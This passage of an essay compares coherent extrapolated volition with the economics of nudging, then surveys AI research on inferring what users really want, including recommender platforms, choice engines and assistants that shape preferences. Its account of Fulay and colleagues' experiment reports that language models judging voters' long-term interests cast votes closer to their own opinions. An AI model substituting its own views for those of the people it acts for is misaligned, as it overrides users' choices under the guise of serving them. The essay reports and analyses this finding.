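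The AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic", to get from a model of Fred's mind to Fred's volition. Ideally, its results would match what we would see if we could add knowledge to a person's mind, let her think for a year, or check her opinions after fifty more years of growing up. Yudkowsky does not say how to program the dynamic.

### The clauses beside the conditions in *Nudge*

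Three of the eight clauses in the definition of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) closely match conditions that Thaler and Sunstein set for a good decision.

| Clause | What the AI has to work out | Nearest condition in *Nudge* |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | What Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was | Complete information |
| "Thought faster" | What he would choose after another week of thought, or with a better brain | Unlimited cognitive abilities |
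| "Were more the people we wished we were" | What he would want if he could change the parts of himself he dislikes | Complete self-control |
| "Had grown up farther together" | What he would come to want among other people who were also learning | None |
| "Converges rather than diverges" | Whether his possible futures lead to the same wish | None |
| "Cohere rather than interfere" | Whether different people's wishes support or oppose one another | None |
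| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Which of his desires he wants the AI to count | None |
| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Whether people would want to rewrite or replace the procedure | None |

No clause deals specifically with full attention, the remaining condition in *Nudge*. The clause about knowing more partly covers it, since a customer who overlooks the apples at the back of the counter does not know they are there.

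The clause about growing up together is new. Thaler and Sunstein's ideal chooser has better information and more willpower, but does not interact with other people. Yudkowsky does not want the AI to predict who Fred would become alone in a padded cell, both because real people influence one another and because he thinks company can make them nicer. This is more realistic, but it makes the outcome depend on the company people keep. Jane, the customer who loves cake, might have said that most people she knows eat as much sugar as she does. An extrapolated Jane might give up cake if she grew up among dieticians and keep eating it if she grew up among pastry cooks. People who have grown up together may agree because they found a good reason or because they copied each other.

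The clause about which desires to count also departs from the economists' methods. In preference purification, the analyst decides which influences are errors, whereas under CEV the AI would first ask whether Fred wants a desire included and only then what he wants. This could lead to an endless series of questions, since his answer may depend on which desires he counts. Yudkowsky's solution is to proceed in steps. The AI can ask how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, and then ask the resulting Fred the same question, but it cannot start by asking how he would define it if he were wiser.

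The programmers still have to specify the first step. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting points might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He accepts this as long as people end up somewhere good to live. Thaler and Sunstein could not accept it, because they promised to follow the judgement people already have.

### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky proposes three provisional measures of how far an AI should trust an extrapolation. One is distance, or how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard it explained. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

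Spread is how unpredictable the result is. There is no spread if Fred will certainly want a banana tomorrow, but there is some if he has a 30 percent chance of wanting one.

Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled about the banana if he will not want it when he gets it but will complain if he doesn't. Joe is muddled in the same way, because he would regret either the cake or the fruit.

Mary is a harder case because she would be content with either health plan. Once we know her default, we can predict her wishes, and she would readily agree with them. An AI that measured distance, spread and muddle separately under each default could find nothing wrong, even though the default had determined which plan she wanted. To detect that influence, it would have to compare her wishes under the two defaults.

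When the chaos was too great, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. He also wanted it to be slower to steer people towards something than to warn them off. For example, if people's distant future selves had an 80 percent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, though it might stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

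Yudkowsky sets a stricter standard for human helpers than Thaler and Sunstein do. He says a friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons are that people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for those people's own good. These are also reasons to distrust an AI, unless somebody can show that it predicts better and has no such tendency to interfere.

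### Yudkowsky's later position

In 2004 Yudkowsky warned that he might scrap the whole idea within a year. Within two days of first writing the essay, he decided that his rules about agreement and influence should not bind the AI at the start, because they might make it too hard for humanity to choose better ones.

Yudkowsky still considers coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) an ideal but no longer thinks anyone should try it first. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a reference website he wrote for, describes CEV as what people should ideally do with a superintelligence if they could reliably give it very complicated goals. On this view, the first advanced AI should carry out limited tasks, because an AI with an open-ended mission is harder to make safe. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV probably was not a good thing for people of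 ordinary human intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to think.

### The order of the arguments

Infante and colleagues argued that SuperReasoner, a hypothetical person who knows everything and reasons perfectly, might still take whichever snack is at the front. The display may no longer matter to an extrapolated person, because she is no longer choosing in the cafeteria. But she has to receive facts and arguments in some order, which might also influence her, and even ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

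For questions of fact, the order in which someone receives evidence need not matter. Anyone who applies probability theory correctly to the same evidence ends up with the same beliefs, so Fred will conclude that the diamond is in box B whether he looks into A or B first. Joe has no such rule for weighing enjoyment against health. He may come to see cake as a danger that happens to taste good if he hears about his arteries first, or as a pleasure with a small risk attached if he hears about the taste first. By the time he hears later arguments, he already has a view of what sort of eater he is.

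Thinking faster would not remove this effect, though the effect might be small. Nobody can test it on an extrapolated person. The Cornell students who reconsidered their imaginary investments give only a hint, since their final answers matched across sessions only slightly more often than their first answers did.

Order effects are a smaller problem for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) than for preference purification. An economist who assumes that Joe has a hidden preference ranking will compute one whether or not it exists, whereas Yudkowsky wants the AI to report how unpredictable its extrapolation is, which he calls "spread". When people asked him how the AI would force volitions to agree, he answered that it would not, and that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent.

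But the AI will find this spread only if it looks for it. If it always presented the arguments to Joe in alphabetical order, it might get the same answer a thousand times and conclude that his preference was settled. The programmers' choice of what to vary therefore affects how much spread the AI finds.

Arbital discusses a similar case, in which a person prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One suggestion is that the AI work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. If her answer would vary wildly depending on how this was explained to her, the AI should fall back on something simpler. It could give her what she would pick from all three, or what she would enjoy most, or it could let her choose her own toppings and just make sure that the pizza is not poisonous. Critics of purification would have little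 reason to object to the last option. The first two may give different answers, and what she picks from all three may depend on how the menu lists them.

### Wishes about oneself

The clause about the people we wish we were starts from wishes people actually have, so it is closer to Sugden's narrow reading, which covers only failures that people admit. If Ted smokes and wishes he did not, the AI can rely on that wish without assuming that a perfectly rational Ted exists inside the real one.

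Yudkowsky's main example goes further than the narrow reading. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up that reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a celestial being who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger over the years, even after he stopped believing in celestial beings, and if he felt less hatred, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

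Fred, unlike Ted, does not think he is failing. He has a false belief about his own motives, and when he learns the truth, the plan is wrong by a standard he already holds. This resembles the case of Meredith and the calorie counts, where Sugden accepted that the "as judged by themselves" standard works. The correction would be harder to defend if the AI also had to supply the standard.

The clause gives less guidance when people's wishes about themselves change with the setting. Joe wishes he were more disciplined when he is at the mirror, but at the counter he may wish he were someone who enjoys life and doesn't fuss about his waistline. The question of which snack he really prefers then becomes a question of which person he really wants to be. Yudkowsky recognised that such uncertainty could affect millions of other decisions. He also thought the clause could sometimes reduce spread, as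 with someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City who would move to Australia if she were nicer.

In Sugden's revised questionnaire, Jane approves of breaking her resolution to eat less cake, which raises a different difficulty. An AI that looked only at the resolution would infer that she needed more self-control. But the person she wishes to be is not obsessive about resolutions, so on the most natural reading of the clause, the AI should leave her alone. Arbital's version lists greater self-control as part of extrapolation, but adds that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Thaler and Sunstein sided with the planner, which Jane does not always do.

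### One hundred extrapolations of one person

Suppose an AI extrapolates a doctor called Clara a hundred times, varying the order in which she meets arguments and experiences. In 60 runs she comes to care most about scientific discovery, and in the other 40 about the people close to her. The real Clara has been offered a research post abroad, far from her ageing parents. The 60 versions of her who care most about discovery would take the post, and the other 40 would stay.

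The AI could follow the majority and help her go. Whether that makes sense depends partly on where the 60 came from. Suppose half the runs began with arguments for discovery and half with arguments for family. Here are two ways they could total 60.

| Arguments that came first | Runs | Discovery / family, if order matters | Discovery / family, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 50 | 45 / 5 | 30 / 20 |
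| Family | 50 | 15 / 35 | 30 / 20 |
| Total | 100 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

If order matters, the majority depends on how the programmers begin the runs. Had they begun 90 of the runs with family, about 27 of those and 9 of the other 10 would have ended at discovery. That is about 36 of 100, so the AI would have helped Clara stay.

If order does not matter, the majority is more stable, but it is still hard to say why Clara should follow it. When 60 out of 100 doctors agree on a diagnosis, we have reason to trust them because each is trying to identify a disease that the patient either has or does not have. Clara's extrapolations are evidence of this kind only if she already has a preference to be discovered. Otherwise the 60 percent describes how she might develop. It is also not obvious that each run should count equally. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear wish among 10 percent of humanity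 might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60 percent. The same might be true of the 40 versions of Clara in the minority if they would bitterly regret going and the other 60 would only mildly regret staying, but then the AI needs a scale for comparing the regrets of people who care about different things.

An AI that settles such questions may also bring in its own opinions. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, found that when language models judged what would serve simulated voters' long-term interests, the models' votes on contested issues moved towards their own default views.

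Alternatively, the AI could act only on the wishes that all the extrapolations share. All 100 may want Clara's parents to have good care and want her to keep her medical licence, so the AI can look for a nurse and remind her to renew the licence. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is similar, but it uses choices under different displays instead of extrapolations. Neither approach helps Clara decide about the post, which is the decision she needs help with.

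All 100 runs could also agree even though some of Clara's possible extrapolations would object. If 1 percent of them would reject something, the chance that 100 independent runs include none of those is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. More runs would catch more objections but leave less on which all the runs agreed, so in practice somebody would have to choose a threshold for the AI, such as 95 percent agreement.

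Yudkowsky's preference for warnings over recommendations would probably keep the AI from pushing Clara to move abroad. But if she had already moved and was thinking of coming home, the same caution would keep it from pushing her to return. She would tend to stay wherever she was, just as Mary keeps whichever plan she has. Such caution may be prudent for a powerful machine, but it does not show which life Clara prefers.

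Finally, the AI could describe both futures to Clara and ask which she prefers. Her answer might depend on which future it described first, or on hearing that 60 of her possible selves had gone abroad. The AI could leave out the numbers, describe the futures in one order this week and the other next week, and see whether she gives the same answer. If she does, it has some evidence of a settled preference. If she doesn't, she can still make up her mind, and the decision will be her own in the way Savage's revised choice was his.

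Yudkowsky might not want the AI to show Clara her hundred futures. He thought a CEV would harm people if it argued with them or displayed its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies rather than consult their extrapolated selves. But he also wanted the AI to leave options open where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made. Clara's choice seems to be one of those decisions. The AI would do best to act on what nearly all her extrapolations share and let her decide about the post, perhaps after asking the employer whether it could wait a year. It can't do this for someone who is unconscious, or for a decision that must be made tonight.

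### The trouble with ideal advisers

Philosophers debated a similar idea before 2004. On an ideal-adviser theory, what is good for Clara is whatever a fully informed and rational version of her would want for her as she actually is. In the 1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that any such adviser could determine what is good for a person.

Sobel argued in 1994 that to compare two lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, and that one person cannot always know both in this way. Someone with wide experience of the world, for example, cannot know what it is like to live a sheltered life with no idea of the alternatives. If the adviser lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before beginning the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she might still be unable to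 weigh them from a single point of view. Sobel also worried that she might see Clara's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and think Clara better off dead.

Rosati added in 1995 that appreciating a life takes a certain kind of personality. An adviser who could appreciate every life open to Clara might need traits so different from Clara's that the adviser would no longer be recognisably Clara, and Clara could reasonably ask why she should defer to a stranger. Yudkowsky's measure of distance is a partial answer, since the AI would give less weight to selves that Clara could not understand, but it would then rely less on the selves who knew most.

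In his 2005 paper "Why Idealize?", David Enoch asked why people's idealised attitudes should count for more than their actual ones. It makes sense to consult an accurate watch because there is a correct time for it to show. Someone who thinks value depends on our attitudes cannot give the same reason for favouring idealised ones, because on her view there is no independent fact for better attitudes to track.

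Fred's diamond suggests a reply. He wanted the box with the diamond, so his actual desire explains why his better-informed choice should count. Sobel later defended idealisation on similar lines. Ted's wish to stop smoking likewise explains why the clause about the people we wish we were should count. The reply does not cover changes that nobody asked for. If growing up among pastry cooks would make Jane care less about her health, nothing she wants now explains why the AI should act on that change.

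Defenders of CEV can also claim less for it than the philosophers claimed for the ideal adviser. In a 2012 LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author pointed out that CEV is a proposed way to find out what is valuable, whereas ideal-adviser theories are accounts of what value consists in. An imperfect adviser can still provide good evidence of what is valuable, just as Hausman treats preferences as evidence of well-being. It is less clear that Yudkowsky can take this position, because Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents extrapolation as an account of what we mean by "right".

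A comment under the post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes a method that needs no adviser. The AI builds a model of how a person makes decisions and separates her values from her beliefs. It then replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. If she reaches for a glass of bleach believing it is water, the AI concludes that she wants water. This method doesn't require anyone to live through every possible life, but it works only if values can be cleanly separated from beliefs. Sunstein doubted that this is possible even for Norma's liking for apples.

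The LessWrong post also drew on Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote. If the delegates were different versions of Clara, none of them would need to know every life she could lead.

The result would depend on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, a delegate chosen at random would take over. Yudkowsky's 2023 note credits Thomas Cederborg with a serious objection to this rule. Suppose 1 percent of delegates want to create a hell for everybody else, and that for the others hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to the others, a random dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would rather accept a future worth 0, so the 1 percent can demand nearly everything in return for not doing harm. Clara's possible selves probably include nobody that malicious,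 but a few fanatical ones could exploit the same rule.

### Carlsmith on becoming someone

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a broader conclusion from difficulties like these. He examines the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. He sees its appeal. If Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail but wishes she did not, it is natural to say that the desire does not reflect what she really values.

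But people can idealise themselves in many ways. If these lead to different values, Harriet needs a standard for choosing between them, and she can't get it from her idealised self without first deciding which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith concludes that a person can't forever try to approximate the self she would become. She has to create herself, often here and now, and her hypothetical selves have only the authority she gives them.

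On this view, Clara makes no mistake if she sides with the 40. She can learn from her extrapolations what she has overlooked, such as how lonely she would be abroad, but she still has to decide for herself. Similarly, Yudkowsky thought in 2004 that there was unlikely to be one grand theory of morality for everyone to discover. If there isn't one, people will have to settle the answer "by making the decision". He trusted extrapolation to predict how they would make it, but Carlsmith's argument suggests that where the predictions differ, nobody has made the decision yet.

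Someone could object that a person who has to create herself now will be influenced by her current mood and setting. If Joe decides at the mirror to be disciplined, the mirror has influenced him as the display does in the cafeteria. Carlsmith can accept this because he does not claim that Joe is discovering an existing self. But his view gives no guidance on how an AI should act for Joe before Joe has decided.

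### Repairs and arbitrary rules

An AI could also change people much less. Beck's structural view of rationality requires only that a person's attitudes fit together, so the AI would look for conflicts among them and make the smallest change that removed each one. It would tell Fred about the diamond without predicting who he would be after fifty years of education. Rosati's worry about strangers would hardly arise, because the corrected Fred would be nearly the same as the real one. But this method gives no guidance on the research post, because Clara can consistently care about both discovery and her parents.

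When the AI has to act and Clara cannot answer, it will need a rule for choosing, such as following the majority of her extrapolations. Infante and colleagues allow economists to use such rules, which they call regularisation, as long as the economists do not claim to have found an existing preference. The people who run the AI could likewise tell Clara that 60 of 100 extrapolations favoured the post and that they had settled on a majority rule beforehand. She could then object to the rule, ask how they had ordered the arguments, or reverse the decision if there was still time. She would find it much harder to argue if they told her that she had really wanted to go abroad.

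Arbital suggests an equally modest approach when two people want different kinds of juice and the AI can bring only one. If no juice suits both, the AI should toss a coin to decide who gets their way, then bring a juice that person likes and the other doesn't much mind. The coin toss is arbitrary, but it settles the conflict without claiming that the loser secretly wanted the other juice.

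## AI systems that estimate what a user really wants (2016–2026)

Nobody can run a hundred extrapolations of Clara, so today's recommendation systems and AI assistants rely on weaker evidence, such as what people click on, buy or ask for. Like economists, they must infer what a person wants from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how well a system could do this in the most favourable case, where it can already predict everything a person will do.

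### A goal and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The first is a reward function, R, which gives every action in every situation a number for how much she wants it. The second is a planner, p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her skill, bias and confusion. Her behaviour, π, is what the planner makes of the reward function:

p(R) = π.

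The system knows π and has to work out p and R.

A customer who takes the cake may want cake and be good at getting what she wants. She may also want fruit but plan so badly that she always does whatever serves that goal worst. Or she may want nothing in particular and take the cake because it is in front of her.

Suppose we move the food to learn more, and she takes whichever is in front, the cake or the fruit. At least five explanations fit her choices.

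| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Whichever snack is in front | Perfectly well |
| Whichever snack is at the back | As badly as possible |
| Nothing in particular | By habit, taking what is in front |
| Fruit | Well, unless cake in front distracts her |
| Cake | Well, unless fruit in front distracts her |

All five predict the same choices under both displays, so watching her for longer will not distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. The proof takes one line, because we can pick a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the goal is. They also give a result by Tom Everitt and co-authors on how badly an AI can do when it doesn't know the person's goal. Whatever the AI does, there is some goal by which it falls short of the best it could have done by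 at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the customer's behaviour. The explanations in the first three rows of the table need almost nothing more, since a program can build them from a description of the behaviour in a few extra steps, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Those in the fourth and fifth rows also have to specify what distracts her, and how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any realistic account of human bias will need a lot of such detail, though they offer this only as a conjecture.

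Choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour does not even show whether she wants something or wants to avoid it. If we reverse the sign of everything she values, and also make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever goal it receives, her behaviour stays the same and the explanation is hardly any longer.

This result is in one respect stronger than Infante and colleagues' point that a change in someone's choices does not prove an error, because it holds even for a system that knows everything people do. It is also more modest, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a reasonable account of what the person wants exists and ask only whether a system could find it. The third row suggests that behaviour alone cannot confirm that assumption either.

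They conclude that the system needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. But such judgements also vary between cultures and individuals, and with the order of the questions, so an explanation of the customer's behaviour will partly reflect whoever produced it.

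Most everyday purposes require only mild assumptions. If we assume that people usually know what they are trying to get and tell the truth about it, we can ask the customer and rule out the perfectly bad planner. A cafeteria director who follows *Nudge* needs an uncontroversial assumption that favours the fourth row over the fifth, which is much harder to find.

### Attempts to learn people's biases

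In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman published a method for inferring a person's preferences and biases together. It assumes that people may have false beliefs and may give extra weight to immediate rewards. In one example, someone passes the window of a doughnut shop and goes in, although another branch was closer to where she started. She would have gone to the closer branch if she had wanted doughnuts all along, so the program can infer that she was on her way to a vegetarian café further on and gave in to temptation.

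Her route reveals a plan that her final choice does not, but having that plan doesn't prove that she really prefers the café. To conclude that she does, the program has to treat the pull of the doughnuts as a bias, as Thaler and Sunstein treat temptation when they side with the planner against the doer.

Evans and his co-authors had to list the biases in advance. In 2019, Rohin Shah and co-authors tried to learn them from data by training a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned. They also needed assumptions. In one version they gave the network the true goals for some of the tasks, and in another they started it as a nearly rational planner and let it adjust. The gains were modest, partly because the network planned only approximately.

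Developers of AI systems mostly settled for something simpler. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the standard model, in which people choose rationally apart from random noise. The probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

exp(β U(c)),

where U(c) is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's comparisons of answers, relies on a model of this sort.

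Joe takes whichever snack is in front, so random noise describes his choices poorly. Suppose a system estimates his tastes from those choices but ignores the display. If the cake is in front on four days out of five, the system will infer, with β = 1, that cake is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to him than fruit. If the fruit is in front that often, it will infer an equally strong preference for fruit. A system that also arranges the counter could go badly wrong, because it will put the snack it infers he prefers in front, see him take it, and become more confident in that inference. Shopping sites and video feeds have this kind of control over what users see first.

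### The bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that online platforms too often respond to heavy use by offering more of the same, because they treat the time people spend as a measure of how much they benefit. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, or might take it away, as Thaler did with the cashews.

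In their model, a user has two systems. After each post she reads, system 1 takes over with probability p, and she moves on to the next post automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value of v from each post while she is interested, and after each post she remains interested with probability q. Once she loses interest, further posts are worth nothing. For each post she reads, she also gives up W, the value of what she could have been doing instead.

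It follows that if she visits at all, she reads on average 1/(1 − q) posts that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) that she does not. Her average net benefit from a visit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p).

The table gives the results for four versions of a platform, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version | q | p | Posts she wants | Posts she does not want | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
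| More interesting | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | −4 |

The second and third versions both lengthen the average visit from six posts to nine, so a platform that counts posts cannot tell that one is far better for her. The fourth would keep her on the platform for fourteen posts, but she can foresee this and stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who use a platform heavily sometimes quit suddenly. The platform in their model can make these mistakes even though it aims only to benefit its users.

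The last column includes only what matters to system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat those of system 2 as her "actual" preferences. Infante and colleagues object to that step. If we also counted the pleasure of the unwanted posts, at 1 per post, the original and the more tempting version would each be worth 5. Jane, who approves of some of her lapses, might want us to count it.

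Platforms can also ask people what they think of individual posts. In an audit of Twitter published in 2025, Smitha Milli and co-authors compared the latest posts from accounts people followed with posts that the platform had ranked by predicted engagement. People liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, but they did not prefer the ranked political posts, which tended to be angrier and made them feel worse about the other side. This is good evidence that engagement can be a poor guide to what people say they want, and it doesn't require a theory of two selves. It does not settle whether to believe the click or the statement when someone clicks on an angry post and then says she would rather not have seen it.

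### Choice engines

In a 2024 paper, Sunstein was more hopeful about what AI could do for consumers. He proposed "choice engines", AI tools that recommend products to people who lack information or neglect costs they will bear later. For example, someone buying a car may give too little thought to what she will spend on fuel, which a choice engine could calculate for her. He wanted people to remain free to reject the advice, because they care about different things. He also warned that self-interested companies could use such tools to exploit consumers, and that the AI might be biased itself. He returned to the subject in 2025 and again in a 2026 paper called "Liberal AI".

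Choice engines would remove one serious weakness of nudges, which is that they treat different people alike. A pension default is the same for Edna and her colleague with debts, whereas a choice engine can advise each of them differently. But personalized advice only solves the problem of differences between people. An engine with complete information about Mary, who likes whichever health plan she has, would still have to list one plan first, and her preferences would not determine which.

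Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in a 2025 paper, "The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents". He accepted that people who face too many complicated decisions lose control of their lives, and that they will turn to AI for help. But he thought nudging, which seems harmless in one cafeteria, would erode people's autonomy if AI systems framed most of their decisions. He wanted AI to help people inquire for themselves, as Socrates did by asking questions. The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and human autonomy, also worries about people handing their judgement over to machines.

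Sunstein could answer that people already rely on doctors and mechanics without losing their autonomy. That reply is fair when the adviser has expertise the person lacks and both agree on the goal. It is weaker when the adviser's own opinions affect the advice, and the experiment by Fulay and colleagues suggests how much that can matter. They asked language models to vote on behalf of a hundred fictional Americans. As "delegates", the models predicted how each person would vote. As "trustees", they estimated how well each outcome would serve that person in the short and long term, and voted for the outcome with the higher weighted total. The table shows how often the votes on contested policies matched the model's own opinion when the trustee gave most weight to the long term.

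| | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Republican voters, average of four models | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic voters, average of four models | 92% | 86% |

The models' judgments of what was good for Republicans in the long run often matched the models' own preferences.

The trustees looked better on questions where most experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from about 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. But the models' own opinions matched the expert consensus on all of these questions, so a model that ignored the voter and voted its own opinion would have scored just as well. We therefore cannot tell from these votes whether the trustees were reasoning about anyone's interests. The voters were fictional and the models are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. A newer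 model would still be hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of a voter's long-term interests on immigration.

### A conversation about respect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system closer to what Koralus wants, one that helps people work out their own views before it acts on them. They asked 21 people at the University of Waterloo to judge whether a character in a simple apple-picking game was behaving respectfully towards its neighbours. After each person had commented on a few scenes, a language model guessed which features they were going by, suggested others to consider, and asked why those features did or did not matter. It then used the whole conversation to predict that person's judgements of new scenes.

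The system with reflective questions made correct predictions 68 percent of the time (after adjusting for unequal numbers of respectful and disrespectful scenes), compared with 59 percent for a similar system without them. In a second study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and the figures were 65 and 53 percent. With so few people, the true advantage is uncertain. A simple statistical model trained on thirty of each person's answers did better than either system, at 79 percent.

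Blair and colleagues found that people meant very different things by respect. Participants used twelve features in total, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and only one pair relied on the same set. A system that assumed a common definition would have served most of them poorly.

However, the participants judged the new scenes after the conversation, and some said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Part of the system's advantage may therefore come from predicting a definition that it had helped to create. Blair and colleagues do not regard this as a flaw, since they think people construct their preferences and do it better when they reflect. Even if they are right, different suggestions might have produced a different definition. Researchers could test this by suggesting one set of features to half the participants and another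 set to the rest.

### What a good assistant does

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop using preferences as the target. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that some of those values may have no common scale, and that preferences change over time and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to match them. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, as a teacher or a doctor does, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A narrow tool would follow the norms of its task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of a good assistant.

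This approach works well for Mary. A good assistant would explain both health plans accurately, remind her of the deadline, disclose any commission it earned, and perhaps warn her that people tend to keep whatever plan they start with. It can do this without knowing which plan she really prefers. Like Sugden, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look for rules that each person could accept and avoid ranking outcomes on that person's behalf.

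The difficulty returns when an AI's role requires it to judge what is good for someone. If Joe asks his assistant to order lunch, it has to order something. The people who negotiate its standards could tell it to follow his last instruction, follow his usual habit or ask him each time, but any of these rules would be regularisation and would not reveal what Joe wanted.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, suggest that Joe could make this choice himself. They want AI systems that help people flourish, and distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to align his actions with his higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines the goals. Someone like Ted, who smokes and wishes he did not, could ask his assistant to stop suggesting the route past the tobacconist. Sugden could accept this, because Ted has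 said what he wants help with.

Consent helps less if it depends on when the assistant asks for it. Joe might authorise strict guidance while looking in the mirror and refuse it at the counter. People may also agree without much thought, as some gym members apparently did when they signed commitment contracts. An assistant could reduce both problems by asking on several occasions and making the permission easy to withdraw, though someone who wants help with temptation may not want withdrawal to be too easy.

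### Judging by the preferences a person ends up with

If an assistant changes what its user wants, we have to decide which of her preferences to judge it by. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, report an observation by Micah Carroll and co-authors that this choice is already implicit in existing methods. Systems that learn from demonstrations favour the user's earlier preferences, training on human feedback favours those she has after the interaction, and many recommendation systems favour whatever holds her attention now.

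Carroll and his co-authors considered a cautious rule that would allow only actions at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. It resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule and has a similar drawback, which is that it often allows little besides doing nothing.

Kanwal and Tran propose a less restrictive approach. An assistant should pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being within five limits. It should avoid setting her immediate wants against her deeper values, it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and when it is unsure what she wants it should keep her options open. The fourth limit, reflective endorsement, requires that her dissatisfaction with what happened should stay below some threshold when she judges by her final preferences:

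D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is her preferences at the end, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed.

Mary passes this test under either plan, because she comes to prefer the one she has. The choice between the plans therefore depends on the fifth limit, on influence, which restricts how far the user's preferences may differ from those she would have had under some baseline. Suppose we measure Mary's leaning on a scale from −1 for Bronze to +1 for Gold, and the largest difference allowed is 1. A year in Bronze would take her to −0.8 and a year in Gold to +0.8. If her employer treats Bronze as the baseline, putting her in Gold moves her by 1.6 and breaks the limit. The reverse holds if he treats Gold as the baseline, so the limit favors whichever plan he used as the baseline.

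Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on the setting. For an AI tutor it might be a human teacher, because a tutor is meant to change its pupils. They also accept that once preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined until somebody judges which changes are improvements. I think they are right about this, but it means their framework organises the dispute over whose judgement should count without settling it.

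A strict limit on influence has its own risk, which is that an assistant may hold people to what they used to want. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled this mathematically. In their model, an assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and pulls her towards it, while her experience pulls her towards values that suit her circumstances. Suppose her values are at 0 and would suit her new circumstances best at 1. At each step, experience closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and the assistant closes four tenths of the gap between her and its picture. If the assistant never updates the picture, she gets stuck at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. If it moves its picture a tenth of the way towards her at each step, she gets to 1 eventually, but in the long run the gap shrinks by less than 2 percent a step instead of the 10 percent it would shrink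 without the assistant. (This leaves out other people's influence and random variation, which the full model includes.)

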